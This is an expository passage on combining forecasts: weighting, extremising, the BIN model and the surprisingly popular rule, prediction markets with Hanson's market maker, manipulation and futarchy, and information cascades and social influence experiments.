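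Suppose four people forecast whether a ceasefire will last until summer, and say 80%, 70%, 60% and 30%. The mean is 60% and the median is 65%. The person who said 80% has the best record, so that forecast counts double. The person who said 30% has not looked at the question for a month, so that one counts half. The weighted mean is

(2 × 80 + 70 + 60 + 0.5 × 30)/4.5 = 67.8%

To extremise a probability p, replace it with

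pᵃ/[pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where a is a number that researchers estimate from earlier questions. With a = 2, the 67.8% becomes 82%. If a is 1 the forecast stays the same, and if a is less than 1 it moves towards 50%.

The formula is simpler when written in odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it will not. A 70% chance has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Extremising raises the odds to the power a, so with a = 2 they become 5.44, or a probability of 84%.

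Extremising assumes that the crowd's forecast is too cautious. In the ceasefire example, it moves the forecast from 68% to 82%. If events to which this crowd gives 68% really happen 80% of the time, that improves the expected Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, from 0.175 to 0.160. If such events happen only 68% of the time, it worsens the score from 0.218 to 0.237.

The project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. Extremising cannot have contributed to that figure, because it never moves a forecast across 50%. It improves the Brier score by moving forecasts that are already on the right side closer to 0% or 100%.

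Other forecasting platforms use similar steps. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes two methods at Metaculus, a forecasting website. One was a median that gave recent forecasts more weight, and the other weighted forecasters by their past performance and extremised the result. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the mean and median of the first thirty forecasts for each question and found that the median generally did better.

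### Why an average can be too cautious

Suppose five people each start at 50% and move to 70% after seeing evidence. Whether the group should also say 70% depends on what evidence each of them saw.

If all five read the same newspaper article, they share one piece of evidence, so 70% is the right answer. But if each has independent evidence, someone who knew all of it would be much more confident, because by Bayes' rule independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. Each person's evidence moved the odds from 1 to 7/3, so together they justify odds of (7/3)⁵ = 69.2, or a probability of 98.6%. The extremising formula gives the same result with a = 5.

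Real groups fall somewhere in between, because people share some evidence and hold some separately. Forecasts from teammates who have shared everything they know need less extremising than forecasts from people who have never spoken, so an exponent fitted to one group may be badly wrong for another.

The right adjustment also depends on the forecasters' starting point. Suppose the event is rare, so everyone begins at 20%, and five people with separate evidence each arrive at 30%. Each person's evidence favours the event, multiplying its odds by 12/7. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, the five pieces of evidence together justify odds of 3.7 to 1, or a probability of 79%. The standard formula with a = 5 would instead lower 30% to 1.4%, because it treats any forecast below 50% as evidence against the event. The formula works only when 50% is a reasonable starting point, or when the group's shared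 starting point and 50% are both above or both below its final forecast.

An average can also be too cautious when all the forecasters have the same evidence. A probability cannot go above 100%, so someone who ought to say 95% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. Suppose one person overstates the correct odds of 19 by a factor of four, and another understates them by the same factor. They say 98.7% and 82.6%, and their mean is only 90.7%. The Good Judgment Project avoided this by taking the geometric mean of the odds, the nth root of the product of n people's odds. In this example, that gives 95%.

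Individuals, however, are often overconfident, and combining their forecasts passes some of this overconfidence on to the group. In the first year, forecasters who gave a probability of 100% early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time. A crowd can be underconfident or overconfident overall, so the project estimated the exponent from the data instead of assuming one.

### Bias, information and noise

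A forecaster can improve by knowing more, by leaning less in one direction or by being less erratic. A Brier score combines the effects of all three. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, proposed a statistical model, the BIN model, that separates them.

The model treats the event as the result of many signals, some pushing towards it and some against it. Add these up and call the total Z*. The event happens if Z* is greater than zero. Each forecaster picks up some of the relevant signals, along with some irrelevant ones, and adds them up to get a total Z. The model then defines three quantities:

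- Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*. In the tournament data, where "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, a positive bias meant expecting too much change.
- Information is the covariance between Z and Z*, which measures how closely the forecaster's total follows the real one.
- Noise is the rest of the variance in Z.

Z* is scaled to have a variance of 1, and γ is the information. The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the right forecast for someone with no bias or noise, and the model assumes that forecasters do not notice their own bias or noise.

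Suppose γ is 0.5 and the relevant signals a forecaster has seen add up to 0.5. The right forecast is 76%. Irrelevant signals don't change how much the forecaster knows, but they raise the forecast to 92% if they add 0.5 to the total and lower it to 50% if they subtract 0.5.

The designers of the project's interventions had expected them to work by reducing cognitive biases, as Commoncog, a business publication, recounts. The analysis found a larger role for noise. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the paper, lists a small reduction in noise from training and a large one from teamwork, which also gave people better information in the short term and reduced bias in the long term. For superforecasters, too, lower noise was the greatest advantage, although they also had less bias and better information, according to Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?*. (Good Judgment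 is a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' services.)

This makes superforecasters somewhat less valuable to a large crowd than their individual scores suggest, because averaging already removes noise that is independent between forecasters. The average of a hundred erratic forecasters can therefore have some of a superforecaster's steadiness. Averaging cannot make up for missing information or a shared bias in the same way.

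Even so, selecting accurate forecasters improves the averaged forecast. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025) compared elite crowds with less accurate ones and found that the choice of forecasters affected accuracy much more than whether they used a poll or a prediction market.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied the model to methods of combining forecasts. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of scattered information. Averaging treats every disagreement as random error, so when people disagree because they know different things, it loses some of what they know. Extremising tries to recover that loss.

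The division into three parts depends on the model, which assumes that signals are normally distributed and that everyone in an experimental group has the same expected bias, information and noise. Researchers can estimate the model only after many questions have resolved. With a single forecast from each person, no method can fully distinguish people who are guessing from people who know different things.

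### When the minority is right

Forecasters' track records and fitted extremising exponents require past questions with known answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, *Nature*, 2017) proposes a method that needs only the question at hand. It asks people to give their own answer and to predict how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

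Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, historic city. The minority who say no usually know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence does not help because both sides are about equally sure.

People who answer "yes" expect nearly everybody to agree with them, while people who answer "no" know how tempting the wrong answer is and expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a larger "yes" vote than actually occurs, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

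Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, 90% of people would say it is. In the real world, where it is not, 60% say it is. The example assumes that people know both figures but not which world they live in, that they start by thinking the two equally likely, and that they treat their own opinion as evidence.

- Someone who says yes puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and so predicts a yes vote of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.
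- Someone who says no puts the chance at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.
- In the real world, 60% of people make the first prediction and 40% the second, so the average prediction is 73%.

Only 60% vote "yes", compared with an average prediction of 73%, so "no" gets 40% of the vote instead of the predicted 27%. The actual "yes" vote is bound to be below the average prediction because every prediction has to lie between 60% and 90%.

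Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence alone are not enough to identify the right answer. They construct two questions on which ideal reasoners produce the same split of votes and the same levels of confidence, although the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must therefore get one of them wrong.

They tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference was not statistically significant.

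The surprisingly popular rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that the votes would split about evenly. On the art questions, it corrected for professionals' caution. They know that most works are cheap, so they hesitate to call any particular one expensive. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

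In cases like Philadelphia, the rule lets the group match its best members without knowing who they are, which is useful when nobody has a track record. The group does not beat those members, because anyone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital is already right.

The proof assumes that people have a good idea of how others would vote in each possible world, and that the minority's extra evidence is sound. If 10% of people believe a rumour and everyone guesses that only 5% do, the rule selects the rumour. The rule can only find the answer that best fits people's evidence, which may be misleading. A dishonest voter could help a favourite answer by predicting few votes for it, although Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this.

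These experiments used only questions whose answers already existed, but later work has applied the idea to estimation and forecasting. Palley and Satopää (2023) use people's predictions of their peers' answers to weight estimates, and Peker and Wilkening (2025) use such predictions to recalibrate averaged probabilities.

### A test of 516 algorithms

Most studies of aggregation test a few methods chosen by the researchers running them. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) instead invited other researchers to compete under identical conditions. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, they report that 129 teams submitted 516 algorithms for combining the forecasts of 1,182 people. The forecasts covered economics, politics, climate and sports over six months. The organisers registered their plans in advance and reported the results of every algorithm.

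Some algorithms did significantly better than the mean and median. The gains were largest in politics and climate, where algorithms that did well also tended to keep doing well. Good performance was less likely to last in economics and sports.

The researchers then looked for features the successful algorithms shared. Almost none of the features that the participating teams had expected to predict accuracy did so consistently, and neither did the characteristics of the teams. The main exception was the use of past outcomes, usually to calculate each person's earlier errors or to train a model. Algorithms that used past outcomes were more accurate in politics and climate. The teams were also overconfident about how well their own algorithms and other people's would do.

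König-Kersting and colleagues point out that this result contradicts earlier evidence in favour of certain ways of weighting forecasts. It is strongest as evidence against methods that try to identify good forecasters without checking their past accuracy. It does not refute any particular method, because each algorithm combined several choices, and a poor choice could have cancelled out the benefit of a useful feature. But a feature that reliably helped should have had some visible effect across 516 attempts.

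These findings are fairly favourable to the Good Judgment Project's method. Its weights depended on people's past accuracy and its exponent on how earlier questions had turned out. This is the kind of information that still helped, and the project worked in one of the two domains where it did. The project tried many rules before finding its best one, which can make a method look better than it is, but the same rule won in each of four years. However, its 35% gain over a simple average came from one unusually large tournament, with well-educated volunteers and hundreds of resolved questions, so a company that polls 30 employees about next year's sales should not expect as much.

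### When weights are worth having

Even perfect weights often improve an average only a little. In the earlier example of an expert and a weaker colleague with independent errors, equal weights gave a typical error of 9.0. The best weights, 69% for the expert and 31% for the colleague, reduce it to 8.3. In practice, anyone using weights has to estimate them, and a poor estimate can easily make the average less accurate than equal weights would.

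It also takes a long time to learn which forecasters are better. Suppose two people's true average Brier scores are 0.15 and 0.18, a fairly large difference. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two people's scores have a correlation of 0.8 because they find the same questions hard, it takes about 70 questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* gives a formal test of whether a group has collected enough past judgements to trust a weighted average over the simple one.

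Choosing members by their record can fail to improve a combined forecast, even when there is plenty of data. Funk (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, studied combinations of computer models that forecast the course of COVID-19 in Europe. Including more models made the combined forecast more accurate and more stable, but selecting the better models gave no particular advantage. Funk advises organisers of such projects to recruit more participants, up to a moderate number, before trying to improve the individual models. By contrast, the Good Judgment Project gained a great deal from selecting people, probably because its volunteers differed widely in skill and effort and those differences lasted from year to year.

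## Prediction markets

The methods in the previous section need somebody to decide how much each forecast should count. In a prediction market, people decide how much their own forecasts count by choosing how much to bet. They trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and observers read the latest price as the event's probability.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a rail strike happens costs 60 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of a strike is 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying one, and a trader who thinks it is 50% expects to gain 10 cents by selling one. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until nobody wants to trade at the current price.

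People answering a survey gain nothing by checking their facts. In a prediction market on whether a strike will happen, a trader who phones the union and learns that the strike is off can make money, but only by selling, which moves the price towards the truth. People who know little have a reason to bet little or stay out.

Betting also rewards people for using information they have no right to use. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* describes charges against a US soldier who allegedly made more than $400,000 by using private military information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Companies that run internal markets have a related problem. *Crowd Prediction Systems* quotes Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, as saying that the company stopped one project because the questions it most wanted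 answered were so sensitive that anyone who saw the prices would become an insider.

### When the price differs from the average belief

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006), each trader has wealth y, believes that the event has probability q, and tries to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which is a standard way to represent caution about risk. At a price of π, the trader buys

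y(q − π)/[π(1 − π)]

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases match sales only when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. If three equally rich traders believe 50%, 60% and 85%, the price is 65 cents. If the third has twice as much money as each of the others, it is 70 cents. This could make the price more accurate than a plain average if the rich traders became rich by forecasting well.

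The price can be much further from the average belief if traders don't mind risk, as Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004). Each trader then bets their whole budget. At a price of 60 cents, a buyer with $60 can afford 100 contracts, while a seller with the same budget risks 40 cents on each and can afford 150. Trades balance when 60% of the traders are buyers. We can therefore infer from the price only that 60% of traders think the probability is above 60%. The average belief across all traders could be as low as 36%, if the sellers think the event is impossible and the buyers are barely above 60%, or as high as 84%, if the buyers are certain and the sellers are barely below 60%.

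This is an extreme case. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when traders had more typical attitudes to risk and their beliefs were spread over about ten percentage points, the price was usually within about one point of their average belief.

Long waits also distort prices. Suppose everyone knows that an event will happen in two years, and savings accounts pay 5% interest. A dollar in two years is worth 91 cents today, so nobody should pay more than 91 cents for the contract unless the exchange pays interest. If the event is impossible, nobody should pay more than 91 cents to bet against it either, so the price can stay at 9 cents. Prices for distant events therefore tend to be too close to 50%.

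Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, found a similar bias in contracts with ten days or less to run. They used more than 300,000 prices from Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. On average, buyers lost over 60% of their money on contracts priced at 10 cents or less and made a small profit on those above 50 cents. Gamblers call this the favourite–longshot bias. Fees make it slightly worse because Kalshi charges both sides the same amount. For 100 contracts priced at 5 cents, each side pays a fee of 34 cents, which is almost 7% of the buyer's $5 stake but less than 0.4% of the other side's $95.

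### Hanson's automated market maker

An ordinary exchange matches buyers with sellers. If a question interests few people, someone with useful information may find nobody to trade with and have little reason to take part. Robin Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) proposes that a sponsor pay for a program that accepts trades at any time, at prices set by a scoring rule. The system works like an ordinary forecasting score when there is one participant and like a market when there are many.

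The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts that the program has sold on outcome i. The program keeps track of a total,

C = b ln[exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + …]

and charges each trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b)/[exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + …]

so the prices always add up to 1. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how many contracts it takes to move the price.

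In a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100, both prices start at 50% and C starts at 100 ln 2 = 69.3. A trader who believes the chance is 70% buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 70%. That happens when exp(q/100) = 0.7/0.3, which gives q = 84.7 contracts. C is now 120.4, so the trader has paid 51.1. If the event happens, the contracts pay 84.7, a profit of 33.6. If it doesn't, the trader loses the 51.1.

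Both results are 100 times the change in the logarithmic score. Raising the forecast from 50% to 70% improves the score by ln 0.7 − ln 0.5 = 0.336 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.511 if it does not. Because the logarithmic score is proper, a trader who makes only one trade maximizes expected profit by moving the price to their own probability for the event.

If a second trader then moves the price from 70% to 90% and the event happens, that trader earns 100(ln 0.9 − ln 0.7) = 25.1. Together the two traders earn 58.8, which depends only on the first and last prices because the middle price cancels out. The last price cannot exceed 100%, so the sponsor cannot lose more than 100 ln 2 = 69.3, however many people trade. With n outcomes that start out equally likely, the limit is b ln n. A larger b makes it more profitable to correct the price, but it raises the sponsor's maximum loss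 and can leave the price too close to its starting point if few people trade.

### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports a Good Judgment Project experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in an ordinary play-money market or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market once the researchers weighted the forecasts and extremised them (pushed them towards 0 or 1). Their advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

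Part of the market's disadvantage came from its design. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports that in the project's third year, researchers randomly assigned about 1,300 people to an ordinary market or to one that used Hanson's rule. Over 147 questions, the ordinary market had a Brier score of 0.245 on the scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.211 for Hanson's. The gap was widest soon after questions opened, and the ordinary market did worst on questions that attracted fewer than 100 traders, which fits Hanson's argument about thin trading.

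In the fourth year, the project compared large crowds of ordinary forecasters with small crowds of superforecasters. All the markets used Hanson's rule, and the researchers again weighted and extremised the poll forecasts. The table shows Brier scores over 136 questions, on the same scale from 0 to 2.

| System | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
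| Team polls | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Selecting forecasters cut the error by about a fifth in both systems, while the difference between markets and polls could have been due to chance. A simple average of the forecasts from just two elite teams, 24 to 28 people in total, was more accurate than the full algorithm applied to the whole ordinary crowd. The elite crowds were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, but they were no better calibrated.

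The researchers did not assign elite forecasters to the two systems at random, and most of those who had already worked in elite teams chose to stay in those teams. Extremising explains much of the polls' small lead, since applying almost the same correction to the elite market's prices improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161.

Trading profits are a noisier measure of skill than poll scores, because one large bet can decide a year's earnings. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.20 in markets and 0.38 in polls. Still, when the best traders joined elite polling teams, they did as well as people promoted from ordinary polls.

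These experiments all compare one crowd with another, so they don't test whether a market beats its best member. In theory a market should come close to matching that member, because anyone who reliably knows better than the price can profit by correcting it. In practice the price leaves out some of what traders know. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, also asked traders what they believed, and found that combining their answers with the market price gave better forecasts than the price alone.

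### Moving the price on purpose

A candidate's supporters might buy contracts to make the candidate look likely to win. The usual reply is that other traders can easily profit by trading against them, and will quickly push the price back. Colin Camerer tested this at racetracks in the 1990s by placing large bets and cancelling them before the race, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

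*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes Camerer's experiment and reports another with a very different result. Rasooly and Rozzi used 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet with a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. The initial 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. In a smaller experiment, with a currency that people could exchange for dollars, prices also recovered only partly over six days.

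One explanation is that traders learn from the price. A trader who would have estimated 50% sees a price of 55%, suspects that others know something, and doesn't bet against it. This should happen less when traders have another estimate to consult. Where the forecasting website Metaculus had the same question, 47% of the manipulation's effect on the price disappeared within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, although this difference could be due to chance. Markets with more traders also recovered faster.

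These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and each push cost the equivalent of $2 or less. Moving a large market costs far more, but Rasooly and Rozzi expect that the effect of an expensive push might last longer, because other traders would find it harder to reverse and might take the push as a sign of real knowledge. Laboratory evidence is mixed on how well markets resist manipulation. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, present evidence against earlier findings that they resist it well.

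In real markets, it is hard to tell a manipulator from a confident bettor. Before the 2024 US presidential election, one trader using several accounts reportedly bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket, an exchange that runs on cryptocurrency. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) recounts that the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested manipulation, then withdrew the suggestion two weeks later when the trader's identity and motive became known. Trump won, and Polymarket's price for him had averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's in the last month before the election.

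### Choosing policies by conditional markets

Hanson has proposed that governments use markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. Voters and their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare. Traders would then bet on how high that measure would be if a proposed policy passed, and how high if the policy failed. The policy would pass if traders expected the measure to be higher with it than without it. The exchange would cancel all bets on the option not chosen and return the money.

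Because of these refunds, the price of a bet on success if the policy passes should equal the conditional probability

P(success | policy) = P(success and policy)/P(policy)

The logarithmic rule suits conditional bets. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, reports that it is the only market scoring rule under which a bet on one event given another leaves the probability of the second event unchanged. For example, a bet that sales will rise if a firm hires a new manager does not change the forecast of whether the firm will hire one.

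But a conditional probability can reflect correlation as well as cause. Suppose a board may dismiss its chief executive, and traders bet on whether the company will meet its profit target. The company has an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of being in trouble, and only the board knows which. Dismissal would raise the chance of meeting the target from 70% to 80% if the company is healthy, and from 20% to 30% if it is in trouble. The board would dismiss the chief executive in 10% of the healthy cases and 90% of the troubled ones.

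- If the board dismisses the chief executive, the chance of meeting the target is (0.08 × 80% + 0.18 × 30%)/0.26 = 45%.
- If the chief executive stays, it is (0.72 × 70% + 0.02 × 20%)/0.74 = 69%.

The prices make dismissal look 23 points worse, although it would help by 10 points. The traders have made no mistake, since a dismissal would be a sign that the company is in trouble.

Defenders of conditional markets reply that the distortion comes from the board's private knowledge. Much of it goes away if the decision follows the prices, or if insiders can trade and reveal what they know before the decision. Early prices may still mislead, because a policy will pass only if later traders bring favourable news, and early traders will take that into account. Prices just before the decision are less affected.

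Another reply is to make some decisions at random. If the board tossed a coin, the chance of meeting the target would be 70% with dismissal and 60% without, and the difference would be the true effect of dismissal. A government could make one decision in twenty at random and count only the bets on those. But the exchange would then cancel 95% of the bets, giving traders less reason to do research, and the government would sometimes adopt the worse policy.

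Refunds also make manipulation cheaper. A trader who wants policy A can bet heavily against policy B and get the money back once B loses. In the online experiments in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, participants did this only when they were the sole trader, could move the price far enough, and knew the decision would closely follow the price. Adding a second trader eliminated the manipulation, but a company that stands to gain billions from a law would have a much stronger motive than these participants.

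### The large commercial markets

Kalshi and Polymarket had their best-known success in the 2024 presidential election. Crane and Strumpf, whose data came partly from Kalshi, compared daily forecasts over the last month of the campaign. On the Brier scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, Polymarket scored 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185, while three models based on opinion polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from one election. The exchanges scored better because they gave Trump an average chance of 57% to 60%, while the models gave him 50% or 51%, and he won.

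The gap was much smaller in the 19 Senate races, which are a somewhat better test. Both exchanges scored 0.090, compared with 0.094 for the FiveThirtyEight model and 0.108 for *The Economist*'s. In 24 House races, FiveThirtyEight beat Kalshi by 0.192 to 0.241. Traders had staked only $236,000 on those races in total, so thin trading may explain the result, but six days of prices are too few to be sure.

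Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30, but Crane and Strumpf found that this didn't bias the price towards the candidate those traders preferred. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But people with more than 100 trades, whom a poll of the same traders would have counted the same as everyone else, accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the area where they lived.

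Comparisons between exchanges are less clear. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 elections. PredictIt, a small exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, predicted 93% of its markets better than chance, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. The exchanges did not all list the same questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. On the presidential race, which all three covered, Crane and Strumpf found PredictIt the least accurate, with a score of 0.219.

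Even an accurate market's prices may need adjusting. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices were usually too close to 50%. A political contract on Kalshi that cost 70 cents a week before the result had about an 83% chance of paying out, which is what the extremising formula gives with a = 1.83. Weather prices in the last two days were too far from 50%, and sports prices were about right, so one correction cannot suit every subject. Le also estimates that about half of the measured variation is statistical noise.

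Prediction markets had a mixed record in 2026. Shortly before the US midterm elections, Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report of big surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. Even well-calibrated prices produce some surprises. The markets then predicted the Democrats' midterm victory, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets were no more accurate than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign, but were more accurate near Election Day, as the polls went out of date.

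The R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket both announced that their favourites won 98% of the races. But most American races have an obvious favourite, and a forecaster who gave each of the markets' favourites a 51% chance would also have been right 98% of the time.

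## What discussion and networks do to a group's accuracy

Traders in a market learn from one another mostly through the price. In most groups, people hear each other's opinions directly, which can raise or lower the group's accuracy. Someone who knows the answer can correct everyone else, but a confident early speaker can spread a mistake to the whole group.

### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence because of what others have already chosen. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a model in which people choose one after another, and each person sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

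Suppose a new kind of boiler is equally likely to be good or bad, and households decide in turn whether to buy one. Each household's research points to the right answer two times out of three.

- Ann chooses first and has only her own research to go on. It is favourable, so she buys.
- Bob sees that Ann bought and infers that her research was favourable. If his is favourable too, he buys. If it is unfavourable, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin.
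- Carol sees that both of them bought. Ann's research was certainly favourable and Bob's probably was, so the chance that the boiler is good is 5/7, or 71%. Unfavourable research of her own would only lower this to 56%, so she buys whatever she finds.

Dan, who chooses next, therefore learns nothing about Carol's research from her purchase. He is in the same position as she was, so he buys too, and so does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had chosen differently from each other, their choices would have cancelled out and Carol would have been in the same position as Ann.

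With these numbers, a cascade has started by the second choice 78% of the time and by the fourth 95% of the time. Two in seven cascades settle on the wrong answer. The thousandth household is right about 71% of the time, hardly better than the 67% it would achieve with its own research alone. But if 101 households had each written down what their own research showed, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

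Cascades are also fragile. Suppose a magazine publishes one unfavourable test of the boiler, no more reliable than a single household's research. The next household whose own research is unfavourable will refuse to buy, even if thousands have bought before it. Bikhchandani and colleagues think this helps explain why fads come and go so abruptly. They also cite evidence that patients turn down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue did.

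Laboratory tests partly support the model. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid people to take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Each person saw a private draw and heard the earlier guesses, and cascades were common. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' guesses much better than rational updating did. People who stick to their own evidence are sometimes wrong when the crowd is right, but their guesses give later guessers new information.

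The model assumes that people see only each other's choices. If they could also see each other's evidence, they would eventually settle on the right answer. A numerical estimate reveals more than a yes or no, so one might expect groups that exchange numbers to do better.

### Two experiments with seemingly opposite results

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, giving five estimates for each. Between estimates, students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and no estimates from others for the remaining two. They earned money for being close to the truth but not for agreeing with each other.

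In one question, Lorenz and colleagues asked people how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The answer was 198, but the mean of the first guesses was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The researchers therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large numbers. For this question, it was 174.

Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread of the students' guesses but did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also left the truth closer to the edge of the range of guesses. The researchers ranked each group's 12 guesses and counted how far in from the edge the truth lay, from 0 if it was outside the range to 6 if it was in the middle. Seeing others' estimates lowered this number by about one, while the students became more confident.

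The paper's title overstates its results, since the group's error fell slightly. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread shrinks while the group's error stays the same, the members' own errors must have shrunk too. Centola reports in *The network science of collective intelligence* that a later reanalysis confirmed this. The people most at risk are therefore outsiders, such as a minister who sees 12 advisers agree and takes this as 12 separate pieces of evidence.

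Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. They assigned 1,040 to networks of 40. In the decentralised networks, everyone had four contacts. In the centralised networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to all the others, who were connected only to that person. The remaining 320 worked alone as a control group.

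Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. They first answered alone. People in networks then revised their answers twice, each time after seeing the average of their contacts' answers. The table shows how the group's error changed between the first answer and the third.

| Condition | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
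|---|---|---|
| Decentralised network | −10% | −12% |
| Centralised, central person pulls towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Centralised, central person pulls away from the truth | +19% | +32% |
| Working alone | No significant change | No significant change |

In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as it had in Zurich. But this time individuals' errors fell by 23%, and the group's mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 networks. Centralised networks showed no reliable change overall, because gains and losses roughly cancelled.

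The improvement was modest. In the first round, about 35% of participants were closer to the truth than their group's mean, so even with a 10% smaller error, the mean would still have been much less accurate than the best members' estimates. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals became more accurate but the group's average did not.

### Why influence sometimes helps

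Becker and colleagues explain their results with a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each person's new estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of contacts' estimates

The weight α measures how firmly a person holds their own view. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people who can see each other's estimates guess 100, 130 and 160, so their mean is 130. If everyone has an α of 0.5, they move to 122.5, 130 and 137.5. The guesses are closer together, but the mean is still 130. Now suppose the first person is more confident and has an α of 0.9. That person moves only to 104.5, while the others move as before, and the mean falls to 124.

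The group improves if people who are nearly right change their estimates less than people who are badly wrong. This was the pattern in the experiment, even after the researchers accounted for the tendency of people with bad estimates to be further from their contacts' average. The decentralised groups where the pattern was strongest improved the most.

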